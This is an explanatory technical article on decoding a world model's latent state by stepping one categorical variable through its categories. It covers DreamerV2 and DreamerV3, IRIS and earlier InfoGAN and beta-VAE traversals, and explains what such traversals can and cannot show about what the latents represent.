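# Decoding a world model's latent state while changing one categorical variable at a time: the method and the limits of its evidence

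## What is a world model, and what does its latent state contain?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. The idea is older than deep learning. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces it to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The modern version owes most to David Ha and Schmidhuber, who showed in 2018 that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own networks.

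Many world models compress each moment into a latent state, an internal summary of the current situation, and predict the next latent state from the present one. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, two agents from researchers at Google, part of the latent state is a set of categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a short list. To investigate what one variable represents, an observer can set it to each of its values in turn, keep everything else fixed, and decode each altered state into an image. How much the observer can learn from those images depends on what the latent state contains and how training shaped its contents.

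### An agent that learns a video game from pixels

In the Atari game Pong, two bats return a ball. An agent that learns to play it from only screen images and the score needs four parts. The encoder network compresses the current screen into a short code, and the decoder network turns a code back into a screen. The dynamics model predicts the next code from what came before and the agent's joystick action. The policy, which the Dreamer papers call the actor, chooses the action.

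The agent plays for a while and stores the screens, actions and rewards. The world model trains on those recordings. The policy then trains in imagination, without running the game. The dynamics model produces one latent state after another, and the policy responds to each. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, which introduced DreamerV2, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) trained a separate agent for each of 55 Atari games. During 200 million game steps, an agent's policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs the agent received.

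The policy trains on imagined sequences without using the decoder. Leaving out the images allows 2,500 of these sequences to run in parallel on one graphics processor. In a Dreamer agent, the decoder helps train the world model and lets people view a latent state as an image, but the policy never receives these images.

### The Dreamer equations

Write $x_t$ for the screen at time step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 share the same core, a recurrent state-space model. Its first equation updates the memory:

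$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the recurrent state, a long vector of real numbers, and $f$ is a recurrent network, one whose output feeds back into it at the next step. The update is deterministic and carries information forward. A single Pong screen shows the ball's position but not its direction, which $h_t$ can hold because it depends on earlier screens. This is also why DreamerV2 can take one frame at a time, while many Atari agents need a stack of recent frames.

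The current screen enters through the posterior:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The encoder combines the screen with the memory to produce probabilities for the categorical latent $z_t$, and the model samples $z_t$ from them.

In imagination there is no screen, so the model needs a second set of probabilities, the prior, which depends on the memory alone:

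$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

The prior predicts what the encoder would have produced. While the ball is in mid-flight, a good prior can put nearly all its probability on one outcome. Just before a new serve, it must spread its probability over several outcomes, and the model then samples one at random.

Finally, the decoder produces the image:

$$\hat{x}_t \sim p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

In DreamerV2, the latent state is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. The decoder takes both as input, so the image it produces depends on $h_t$ as well as on the categorical variables in $z_t$. It outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance, so training it amounts to minimizing the squared error of each pixel. The actor, the critic (which estimates future reward), and the networks that predict the reward and the end of the game also take the pair as input.

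The equations do not determine which information is stored in $h_t$ and which in $z_t$. The model computes $h_t$ before it receives the new screen, so only $z_t$ can add information from that screen. But $z_t$ may also repeat information already in $h_t$, and when the prior predicts a category with confidence, this repetition adds almost nothing to the training loss. The position of the ball could therefore be stored in $h_t$, in $z_t$, or in both.

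### The categorical latent

The original Dreamer agent used Gaussian variables for $z$. DreamerV2 replaced them with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 categories. The model stores each variable as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the chosen category and zeros elsewhere. Joined end to end, the 32 vectors have 1,024 entries, 32 of which are 1. There are $32^{32}$, or $2^{160}$, possible combinations.

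For each variable, a network produces one score per category, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A random draw then picks a category according to these probabilities. Once the network has computed the probabilities, each variable's draw is independent of the others. The categories are numbered but have no order, so category 7 is no closer to category 8 than to category 30.

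A random draw creates a difficulty for training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would alter the loss. A small change in a probability usually leaves the drawn category as it was, and occasionally flips it, so the draw has no useful gradient. DreamerV2 gets round this with the straight-through gradient, which takes one line of code:

$$\text{sample} + \text{probs} - \text{stopgrad}(\text{probs})$$

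Suppose a variable with three categories has probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the sample is (1, 0, 0). The two probability terms cancel, so the rest of the network receives exactly (1, 0, 0). The decoder therefore never receives a blend of categories during training. In the backward pass, the program treats the last term as a constant, so the probabilities receive the gradient computed for the sample. The resulting estimate is biased, but it takes little compute and works in practice.

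The change to categorical variables improved play. In the ablation study of DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues found that categorical latents beat Gaussian ones on 42 games, lost on 8 and tied on 5. They did not know why, and offered four hypotheses:

- A categorical prior can match a mixture of categorical posteriors exactly, which a single Gaussian cannot do for a mixture of Gaussians.
- The sparsity of the code may help the model to generalise.
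- The straight-through gradient may make training more stable.
- Discrete variables may suit abrupt events, such as entering a new room or the disappearance of a defeated enemy.

None of these requires that a variable correspond to a separate thing in the game.

In the revised preprint of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), every size of DreamerV3 has the same number of categorical variables, but larger models have more categories per variable. The smallest version, with 12 million parameters, has 16 categories per variable, the 50-million version has 32, the default 200-million version has 64, and the largest, with 400 million, has 96. "32 by 32" therefore describes only the 50-million version. In addition to its categorical variables, the default version has a large continuous memory, a recurrent state of 8,192 numbers.

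DreamerV3 changed the probabilities as well. For a variable with $K$ categories, both the posterior and the prior give category $k$ the probability

$$0.99 \cdot \text{softmax}_k + 0.01 / K$$

Each categorical variable is sampled from a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution. The mixture keeps every probability above zero and prevents the spikes in the loss that the developers had seen in earlier experiments. With 64 categories, the minimum probability is 1 in 6,400. Every category of every variable is therefore sampled occasionally, even those to which the network assigns zero probability.

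### What the training loss rewards

The published version of DreamerV3, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trains all parts of the world model together on one loss, which sums three terms over the time steps of a recorded sequence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \left( 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} \right)$$

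The prediction term measures how well the latent state accounts for the image $x_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the continuation flag $c_t$, which records whether the episode goes on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

The other two terms compare the posterior with the prior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they agree:

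$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \text{KL}[q \,\|\, \text{sg}(p)]\right)$$

The operator sg stops the gradient, so the two terms have the same value but train different networks. The dynamics term pulls the prior towards the posterior, which improves the model's predictions. The representation term, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards the prior, which makes the codes easier to predict. Both terms have a floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). At the floor, a term is constant and has no gradient. Without the floor, the model could settle on a useless solution in which $z$ is perfectly predictable because it contains no information.

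These weights are specific to one version of DreamerV3. The first preprint used a weight of 0.5 for the dynamics term instead. DreamerV2 had no floor on the KL loss. It scaled the whole loss by 0.1 for Atari and by 1 for continuous control, and applied 80% of it to training the prior.

Among the prediction targets, the image matters most. When the DreamerV2 team stopped the image gradients from shaping the latent state, scores fell on 51 of the 55 games. Stopping the reward gradients lowered scores on 22 games, raised them on 15 and made no real difference on 18. The latent state thus serves largely to reconstruct the image, and a reconstruction can be quite accurate even if it omits the most important object. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspected that the reconstruction loss did too little to make the model represent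 the ball.

This loss does not depend on whether a person could name what a variable stands for. If we renumber the categories of one variable, or swap two variables, and rearrange the matching weights in the networks that produce $z$ or take it as input, the loss stays exactly the same. Any meaning a single variable has is a by-product of compression and prediction.

### Factors and disentangled representations

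A factor is a feature of the environment that can vary, such as the height of the ball in Pong. A representation is disentangled when its variables correspond one to one with the factors.

A simplified version of Pong illustrates the difference. The bat is in the upper or lower half of the screen, the ball is in the left or right half, and the model has two variables with two categories each. In a disentangled code, variable A records the bat's position and variable B records the ball's. An entangled code could replace B with a variable C, which takes one category when the scene is "upper bat, left ball" or "lower bat, right ball", and the other category for the remaining two scenes. A and C together identify the scene as well as A and B do, so a decoder can draw a perfect picture from either pair. But changing A while holding C constant moves both the bat and the ball.

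If the memory $h_t$ leaves all four scenes equally likely, the two codes also have the same KL term, so the loss doesn't favor either one. But if the memory determines where the ball is and not where the bat is, A and C vary together. A prior that draws each variable independently can't represent that dependence, so the KL term is larger for the code that uses A and C. The training objective can therefore favor separate factors in some environments, but it doesn't guarantee them in any.

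### Codebook tokens, continuous latents and the current models

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, an Atari agent whose discrete latent has a different structure from Dreamer's. IRIS encodes each frame of 64 by 64 pixels as 16 tokens. Its encoder produces 16 vectors for the frame, replaces each with the nearest of the 512 vectors in a learned codebook, and keeps only that entry's number as the token. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time, using the tokens it has already sampled to predict each new one.

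The IRIS and DreamerV2 codes have similar capacities. The 16 IRIS tokens, with 512 options each, carry at most 144 bits, against 160 for DreamerV2's 32 variables. All 16 IRIS tokens use the same list of options, whereas category 7 of one Dreamer variable is unrelated to category 7 of another. The IRIS decoder reads only the tokens, with no recurrent state, and the IRIS policy acts on the decoded image, so errors in the image affect the agent directly. In the game Alien, Micheli and colleagues found that 16 tokens were too few and that the reconstruction often left out the player's character, which reappeared with 64 tokens.

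Some world models have no decoder. *MuDreamer* (2024), a variant of DreamerV3, learns without reconstructing images, so a changed latent in such a model can't be turned into an image unless someone trains a decoder for it.

Dreamer 4, the newest Dreamer, no longer has a categorical latent (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from recorded play alone. Training starts with a tokenizer, an encoder and decoder for video. The tokenizer applies a projection and then the tanh function, so its output consists of continuous values between −1 and 1, with no list of categories to step through. A separate transformer then learns to predict the frozen tokenizer's representations by removing noise from them in a few steps. *CausalDreamer* (October 2026) builds on a model with the same recipe and represents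 each frame as 64 vectors, each containing 64 numbers between −1 and 1. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) likewise describes continuous latents in the first Dreamer, discrete latents in the second and third, and a grid of continuous latents in the fourth.

Some newer world models also use discrete latents. *Discrete Codebook World Models* (2025) presents a model for continuous control whose latent states are codes from a codebook, and which competes with DreamerV3. But the combination of several categorical variables with a recurrent state belongs to DreamerV2, DreamerV3 and the agents built on them. DreamerV3 is still in use, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, November 2026) took DreamerV3's world model as the common base for comparing 24 ways of rewarding an agent for exploration.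 In the paper's visual tests of control without task training, the version with an image decoder generally did better than two versions without one.

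## How is a traversal of one categorical variable carried out?

A categorical traversal, which steps one categorical variable through its categories and decodes each result, starts from a single latent state, the base state. It requires a trained world model with a decoder and a recording of images and actions from the environment, but no further training. For DreamerV2 or DreamerV3, with $D$ for the decoder, the steps are:

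1. Run the world model on a recorded sequence of images and actions up to time step $t$.
2. Store the recurrent state $h$ and the categorical latent $z$ at that step. Think of $z$ as a table with $N$ one-hot rows, one per variable, and $K$ columns, one per category. Decode the pair to get the base image, $D(h, z)$.
3. Choose a variable $i$.
4. For each category $k$ from 1 to $K$, replace row $i$ with the one-hot vector for $k$. Keep $h$ and the other $N-1$ rows as they are.
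5. Decode each altered state, which gives $D(h, z \text{ with } z_i = k)$.
6. Subtract the base image from each result.
7. Repeat for the other variables, and then for other base states.

In code, for one base state:

```
h, z = run_model(images[:t+1], actions[:t])   # z has N one-hot rows
base = decode(h, z)
for i in range(N):
    for k in range(K):
        z_new = copy(z)
        z_new[i] = one_hot(k, K)
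        diff[i, k] = decode(h, z_new) - base
```

The loop includes the category that variable $i$ already had, and this case can be used to check the code. When $k$ is that category, the altered state equals the base state, so the difference must be zero in every pixel. The decoder adds no random noise, so a nonzero difference points to a bug, such as code that resamples $z$ between the two calls.

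Step 6 subtracts the decoded base image, not the recorded screen. Subtracting the recorded screen would add the reconstruction error to all $K$ difference images, where it would look like an effect of the variable. *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, 2025) describes nearly the same operation for IRIS, which is to replace the token at one position, decode, and take the absolute difference from the decoded reference frame. Absolute differences are easy to display, but they lose the sign. If a light bat moves on a dark background, the signed difference is positive where the bat has arrived and negative where it has left. The absolute difference shows a bright bar in both places, so the reader can't tell which is which.

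Implementations often store $z$ as one long vector instead of a table. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, which documents one implementation, calls $h$ the "belief" and the flattened one-hot sample the "state". With 32 variables of 32 categories, variable $i$ occupies entries $32(i-1)+1$ to $32i$. An edit to the flat vector must change the old 1 to 0 as well as set the new entry to 1, or the variable will hold two categories at once.

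### Choosing the base state

A traversal needs a real or imagined moment to start from because, as Lu points out, no category serves as zero, so an effect is always relative to some reference state. Filling the variable's row with zeros doesn't help, since the decoder never receives a row without a 1 in training. Lu tried two kinds of reference for IRIS, the code of a real frame and an artificial code made from arbitrary tokens. In a Dreamer model, an artificial reference would also need an invented recurrent state of thousands of numbers.

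If the base state comes from the posterior, the observer can compare the base image with the screen that produced the state and check whether anything is missing. A base state from imagination has no such screen, and it contains the model's own prediction errors. However, the actor learns from imagined states, which DreamerV2 generates in 15-step sequences that start from posterior states.

Prediction errors can remove the object being studied. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planned to include the Atari game Breakout in *RolloutFaith*, a study of edits to the internal states of world models. They dropped it because their ball detector found no ball in any of the 1,992 frames that their DreamerV3 model predicted. An observer who starts a traversal from such a state will see no ball, whichever variable changes.

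The position in the recording matters too, because $h$ contains almost no history at the start of an episode. The model needs some real frames first, and Yao and colleagues gave 64 to DreamerV3. The run also has to reset $h$ at the start of each new episode.

The observer has to turn the posterior's probabilities into categories. One option is to take the most probable category of every variable, which gives the same base state each time, but that state can be unusual. If the top category of each of 32 variables has a probability of 0.8, all 32 occur together in only $0.8^{32}$ of samples, or about 1 in 1,260.

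The other option is to sample the base state, as the model does. In DreamerV3, the uniform 1% in the mixture then adds stray categories. Suppose the network puts all its probability on one category for each of the 32 variables, which have 32 categories each. Each variable still has a $0.01 \times 31/32$ chance of landing on a different category, so about 27% of sampled base states would contain at least one stray. Repeating the traversal from several samples drawn at the same time step shows whether a result depends on one of these strays.

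The two options are nearly the same when the posterior is close to certain. *DreamFormer* (2026), a world model for robot manipulation, enlarged the code to 64 variables with 32 categories each. Early in training, its posterior put almost all the probability on a single category per variable, and much of the enlarged latent space went unused. A traversal also steps through the unused categories. Lu found the same problem in IRIS, where some tokens never appeared in the collected frames, and excluded them from the analysis.

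The decoded image of an unused category depends on the model. DreamerV2 has no uniform mixture, so its decoder may have had almost no training on that category, and the output could be anything. DreamerV3's uniform mixture means the category is sampled occasionally, but at random with respect to the image. The reconstruction loss then favors a decoder that ignores the category and relies on $h$ and the other variables. A blank difference image may therefore mean only that the model doesn't use that category. Printing under each image how often its category occurs in recorded play makes such cases visible.

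### One-hot vectors or probabilities

An observer could also write probabilities into the row, such as 0.5 for each of two categories, and vary them to see how the image changes. The decoder accepts such a row but was never trained on one. If one category places a ball on the left and the other places it on the right, the blend might produce two faint balls, one ball in the middle, or something else. The standard traversal avoids this problem by using one-hot rows.

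Some software produces blends without the user asking for them. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit, *WorldModelLens*, that samples categorical latents with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, whose output can lie between categories. The user should therefore check that every row of the base state contains a single 1.

Editing before the sampling step can also cause errors, because the model may still sample a category other than the intended one. Yao and colleagues change the scores from which DreamerV3 computes its prior probabilities, and the model then applies the uniform mixture and samples. With 16 categories, even a very high score for one category gives it a probability of 0.9906, so about one draw in 107 yields a different category. Writing the one-hot vector directly into $z$ removes this uncertainty.

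### Holding the recurrent state fixed or running the model forward

$h_t$ depends on $z_{t-1}$ and not on $z_t$, so the traversal can change $z_t$ without recomputing $h_t$. Because $h_t$ stays fixed, the difference image shows only how the decoder responds to a change in one row of its input.

Because $h$ stays fixed, it can conflict with the edited variable. For example, if both $h$ and variable $i$ record the ball's position, the decoder receives the old position from $h$ and a new one from $z$ after the edit. It may then draw the ball in the old place, the new place, both or neither. Variable $i$ may therefore carry the position even if the image stays the same. The edit also doesn't show whether the model would ever produce a state with such a conflict.

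Recomputing $h$ makes sense when the observer edits one step earlier, at $z_{t-1}$. The observer then recomputes $h_t$ from the altered value, draws a new $z_t$, and decodes. The recurrent state and possibly all 32 variables now differ from the base, so the image shows the effect of the change under the model's dynamics rather than the decoder's response to a single variable.

To extend the traversal over several steps, the observer decodes the altered state at time $t$, lets the model continue without further images, and decodes each predicted state. The observer also runs the model from the unaltered state with the same actions and random numbers. Sharing the random numbers ensures that the two runs sample different categories only where the edit has changed the probabilities. Otherwise, the runs would soon sample different categories by chance, and their images would drift apart even if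 the edit had no effect.

Yao and colleagues ran paired predictions of this kind. In their most basic edit, they replaced the prior scores of all 32 variables at one time step with the posterior scores computed from the real image, and kept $h$ fixed. This is a much larger edit than a traversal, which changes only one variable. They measured how much closer the predicted frames came to the real ones. In Crafter, a survival game on a grid, the gain for DreamerV3 was 2.7 percentage points at the edited step and averaged 1.2 points over the next eight. The corresponding gains were 1.1 and 1.2 points in the platform game CoinRun, and 0.5 and 0.9 points in Cartpole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it. The size of the change in the first image is therefore a poor predictor of the size of later changes.

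They also reset the sampled $z$ to its unedited value one step after the edit, and most of the later effect survived. The effect disappeared when they reset $h$, so the recurrent state carries the edit forward after it enters through $z$.

For such runs, *WorldModelLens* automatically records internal values by name and time step, overwrites a chosen one, and replays the sequence. Challagundla and colleagues demonstrated it in full on I-JEPA, an image model without a decoder, and listed tests on a full-scale Dreamer as work in progress.

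### How many states a traversal covers

With $N = K = 32$, the code above calls the decoder 1,024 times for one base state. In 32 of those calls the category is the one the variable already had, so they reproduce the base image. The number of distinct latent states is

$$1 + N(K-1) = 1 + 32 \times 31 = 993$$

and there are at most that many distinct images, fewer if some categories decode alike. For the same $h$, the 32 variables have $32^{32}$ joint settings, about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$. Almost all of these differ from the base in many variables at once. A setting picked uniformly at random differs from it in 31 of the 32 on average.

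Changing two variables together already multiplies the work. There are $32 \times 31 / 2 = 496$ pairs of variables, and each pair has $31 \times 31 = 961$ combinations in which both differ from the base, which makes 476,656 further states. Three variables at a time would add about 148 million. The counts grow with the size of DreamerV3:

| DreamerV3 size (parameters) | Categories per variable | Distinct states in a full set of traversals | Two-variable changes | Joint settings |
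|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 16 | 481 | 111,600 | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| 50 million | 32 | 993 | 476,656 | $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ |
| 200 million (default) | 64 | 2,017 | 1,968,624 | $6.3 \times 10^{57}$ |
| 400 million | 96 | 3,041 | 4,476,400 | $2.7 \times 10^{63}$ |

These figures are for a single base state. Each base state has its own $h$, so 100 of them give 99,300 states at the 32-by-32 size. A computer can decode that many easily, but they are too many for a person to inspect one by one.

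The model will never visit most of the $10^{48}$ settings, so nobody needs to see them all. The settings that a traversal leaves out matter if the states the model does visit differ from one another in many variables. This seems to be the case in IRIS. Lu compared pairs of Atari frames that differed in only one attribute, such as the ball's position, and found different tokens at nearly all 16 token positions. If Dreamer's codes behave the same way, even a small event in the game changes many variables at once, and no single-variable traversal can reproduce it. This is easy to measure in a given model by counting how many variables change category from one frame to the next.

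A traversal also leaves open whether effects add up. Take category $a$ of one variable and category $b$ of another, and write $D_a$ and $D_b$ for the images after each single change, $D_{ab}$ for the image after both, and $D_0$ for the base image. The quantity

$$D_{ab} - D_a - D_b + D_0$$

is zero when the joint change equals the sum of the two single changes. The 993 states supply every term except $D_{ab}$. Decoding a random sample of the two-variable changes gives an estimate of how often the quantity is far from zero.

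### Why a row of images has no order

Observers usually print the images of one traversal side by side, from category 1 to category $K$. The categories have no order, although this layout resembles a slider moving from left to right. Any two distinct one-hot vectors differ in exactly two entries and are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the step from category 3 to category 4 is the same size as the step from 3 to 29.

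Two categories can still decode to similar images. When a linear layer multiplies a one-hot row by its weights, it selects the column of weights for the chosen category. If training has made two columns alike, the images will be alike too, wherever the two categories fall in the numbering. The resulting row of $K = 32$ images is an unordered set, so all $32!$ possible orders (about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$) are equally valid.

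For the same reason, a jump between neighboring images isn't evidence that the representation is abrupt or badly organized, and a smooth stretch isn't evidence that the categories form a scale.

Sorting can make a row easier to read. One useful key is the prior probability of each category. Because the prior treats the variables as independent given $h$, changing variable $i$ from its base category $k_0$ to $k$ changes the probability of the whole latent by a simple ratio:

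$$\frac{p(z \text{ with } z_i = k \mid h)}{p(z \mid h)} = \frac{p(z_i = k \mid h)}{p(z_i = k_0 \mid h)}$$

Sorting by $p(z_i = k \mid h)$ therefore ranks the altered states by how probable the model's own prior makes them.

This ranking can mislead because the prior ignores dependence between the variables. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) also identifies this as a potential limitation of Dreamer-type models. Suppose a ball is equally likely to go left or right, and two variables always switch together to record the direction. The prior gives both categories of each variable a probability of 0.5. Changing only one variable produces a mixture of left and right that never occurs, yet this mixture ties for first place in the sorted row.

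The order of the images at the far end of the row is also unreliable. In DreamerV3 with 32 categories, no probability falls below 1 in 3,200. If three categories have nearly all the probability, the other 29 lie just above that minimum, and their order reflects differences too small to matter. The ranking also depends on $h$, so the fifth image in one sorted row and the fifth in the next may show different categories. Printing the category number on each image prevents this confusion.

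Sorting by image similarity is riskier because placing each image next to the one it most resembles makes almost any set appear to change gradually. Thirty-two images with the ball in scattered places can become a row in which the ball seems to travel along a path. The sorting creates this path, and the model may have no variable for position along it. Similarity also depends on how image change is measured. Squared pixel error, for example, gives the same difference from the base image whether the ball has moved just clear of its old position or crossed the screen.

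### An example with three variables

The following example is constructed, and no trained model produced it. A small world model of Pong has three categorical variables, A, B and C, with four categories each. The base state comes from a moment when the player's bat is at mid-height and the ball is left of center. Its code is A = 2, B = 1, C = 3. Traversing all three variables gives $1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$ distinct states:

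| Image | A | B | C | Change from the base image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | None (the base image) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | The player's bat is at the top |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | The player's bat is at the bottom |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No visible change |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | The ball is missing |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | The ball is right of center and the player's bat is slightly lower |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 | The ball is near the upper edge |
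| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No visible change |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No visible change |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Two faint balls, one on each side |

The images don't establish that A represents the height of the player's bat, that B represents the position of the ball, or that C is mostly unused.

The traversal tested A in only one of the 16 joint settings of B and C, so two different models could both produce the ten images in the table. In the first model, A sets the height of the bat in all 16 settings. In the second, A does so only while B is in category 1, so A's label is not accurate for that model. When B is in category 2 and the ball is out of play, A determines which side will serve, and the bat stays where it is. The models differ only in states among the 54 that the traversal left out, 27 with two variables changed and 27 with all three changed.

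Even within the table, B is hard to label, because category 3 moves both the ball and the bat. The label "position of the ball" would leave out the bat's movement in image 6.

Two of C's categories have no visible effect at this base state. The decoder may respond to them only when the ball is missing, or $h$ may already supply the same information. The two faint balls in image 10 are consistent with a conflict between $h$ and $z$, but equally consistent with a category that was rare in the decoder's training.

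The order of the images carries no information. If the categories of A are arranged as 1, 2, 4, 3, the bat appears to descend from top to bottom with a pause in the middle. But an observer chose that order after looking at the images, and the model has no category halfway between 1 and 2.

The narrowest claim that image 2 supports is that switching A from category 2 to category 1 makes the decoder draw the player's bat at the top instead of at mid-height, at this base state, with this recurrent state, B in category 1 and C in category 3. This claim is only about the decoder's response. If the same switch raised the bat in 100 varied base states, the claim would hold for those 100, and it would extend to other states only as far as the 100 were a fair sample of them.

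## How does it differ from other ways of varying a latent and decoding it?

Several years before DreamerV2, researchers were changing one input of an image generator while holding the rest fixed. Most used models of single images, which have no recurrent state or actions, and most varied continuous variables instead of categorical ones. These differences affect what an observer can learn from the decoded images.

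### InfoGAN's categorical code

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) reports an early traversal of a categorical variable. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to turn random numbers into images and a discriminator to tell those images from real ones. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the generator received 62 noise variables, two continuous codes between −1 and 1, and one categorical code with ten equally likely categories.

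Ordinary GAN training gives the generator no reason to use such a code. Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded the generator for mutual information between the code $c$ and the image $G(z, c)$, where $z$ is the noise:

$$I(c; G(z,c)) = H(c) - H(c \mid G(z,c))$$

$H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the category before seeing the image, which is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats for ten equally likely categories. The second term is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. During training, the estimated information quickly reached about 2.30 nats, so the category could almost always be recovered from the image.

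The published figure is a grid with one column for each category and five rows, each with different noise, so it repeats the traversal at five base points. Changing the category changed the digit most of the time. The team also matched each category to a digit and used the code to classify digits, with a 5% error rate. For the control, an ordinary GAN with the same categorical code, the grid had no clear meaning.

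As with the control, no term in Dreamer's loss requires each variable's category to be recoverable from the image. The reconstruction loss rewards the latent state as a whole for carrying information about the image. The InfoGAN grid is therefore a poor guide to how tidy a Dreamer traversal should look.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the columns of the digit grid for display, since the categories have no order. For faces and chairs, they trained five times and printed the result closest to earlier work that had used labels, so the figures show what the method can produce but not how often it does so.

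On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, one categorical code divided the direction of the face into steps, and another ran roughly from less hair to more. A categorical variable can therefore represent a continuous feature by dividing it into bins.

### Continuous traversals

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE) instead of a GAN. A VAE has an encoder, so a traversal can start from a real image. The encoder gives each continuous latent a mean and a variance, and training maximizes

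$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \beta \, \text{KL}[q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)]$$

The prior $p(z)$ is usually a standard normal distribution for each latent. With $\beta = 1$ the model is an ordinary VAE, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes information in the latents more heavily. To make a traversal, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) encodes a seed image, moves one latent from −3 to 3 while holding the others at their inferred values, and decodes each result.

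When the data have no labels, Higgins and colleagues allow researchers to choose $\beta$ by visual inspection. If researchers use traversals to make that choice, the same traversals are weaker evidence that the model is disentangled.

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 world model used a VAE to compress each frame of a car-racing game into 32 continuous numbers. In the online version of their paper, readers can change these numbers with sliders and see the effect on the reconstructed frame. The decoder uses only these numbers, not the memory held in a separate recurrent network, so the memory can't conflict with a slider setting the way Dreamer's $h$ can conflict with an edited category.

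A continuous latent has no complete list of values, so the observer must choose a range and a step size. *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement* (2019) sweeps from −2 to 2, which covers about 95% of a standard normal distribution. A sweep from −3 to 3 covers 99.7%. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) sweeps from −5 to 5, and a standard normal distribution produces a value outside that range about once in 1.7 million draws. A feature that appears only at 4 would show up only in the widest of these three sweeps.

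The latents may not follow the prior either. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) reports irregular ranges in some dimensions, and replaces the fixed limits with 1.5 times the minimum and maximum observed in a batch of 128 images. For a latent spread on both sides of zero, a third of that sweep lies outside the observed values. Values outside the usual range can still give good images. Chen and colleagues trained their continuous codes between −1 and 1, showed images for codes from −2 to 2, and found that the digits still changed meaningfully.

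A smooth row of decoded images is not evidence that the underlying feature is continuous. This kind of decoder is a continuous function, so a small enough step in the latent always produces a small change in the image. In one sweep from *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, an 8 became a 6 at one end and a 3 at the other. The images have to pass through shapes between those digits, even though a digit's identity has no halfway value.

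**The rotation of the axes.** Suppose a VAE trained on Pong stores the ball's horizontal position in $z_1$ and the bat's height in $z_2$, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new latents are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images. But traversing $z_1'$ moves the ball and the bat together, while traversing $z_1$ moves only the ball.

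The prior fits both versions equally well, but the encoder may not be able to represent both. A VAE's encoder usually treats the latents as independent given the image. If it assigns them variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the rotated latents have covariance $(\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2)/2$, which such an encoder can't represent unless the two variances are equal. The loss can therefore favor the original axes, but only when the model records one feature more precisely than the other.

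The axes line up with the features in some experiments but not in others. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* compares two models of a blob that varies only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents, while a β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) examines 130 β-VAEs on images that vary in rotation and lighting. Even in the models that ranked highest on an unsupervised measure of disentanglement, every latent changed both features.

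### What categories solve and what they complicate

The observer can try all $K$ categories, so there is no range or step size to choose. One-hot edits also avoid intermediate values. Rotation within a variable is no longer a problem, because a rotated one-hot vector is generally not one-hot. The only linear maps that map the set of one-hot vectors onto itself are those that renumber the categories.

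A categorical variable can still mix features. In the simplified Pong with four scenes and two variables of two categories each, there are $4! = 24$ ways to assign the scenes to the codes. In 8 of them, each variable encodes one feature, and these 8 differ only in which variable encodes which feature and how the categories are numbered. In the other 16, one variable mixes the two features, as variable C did in the earlier example. Categorical variables therefore replace a continuous family of rotations with a finite set of recodings.

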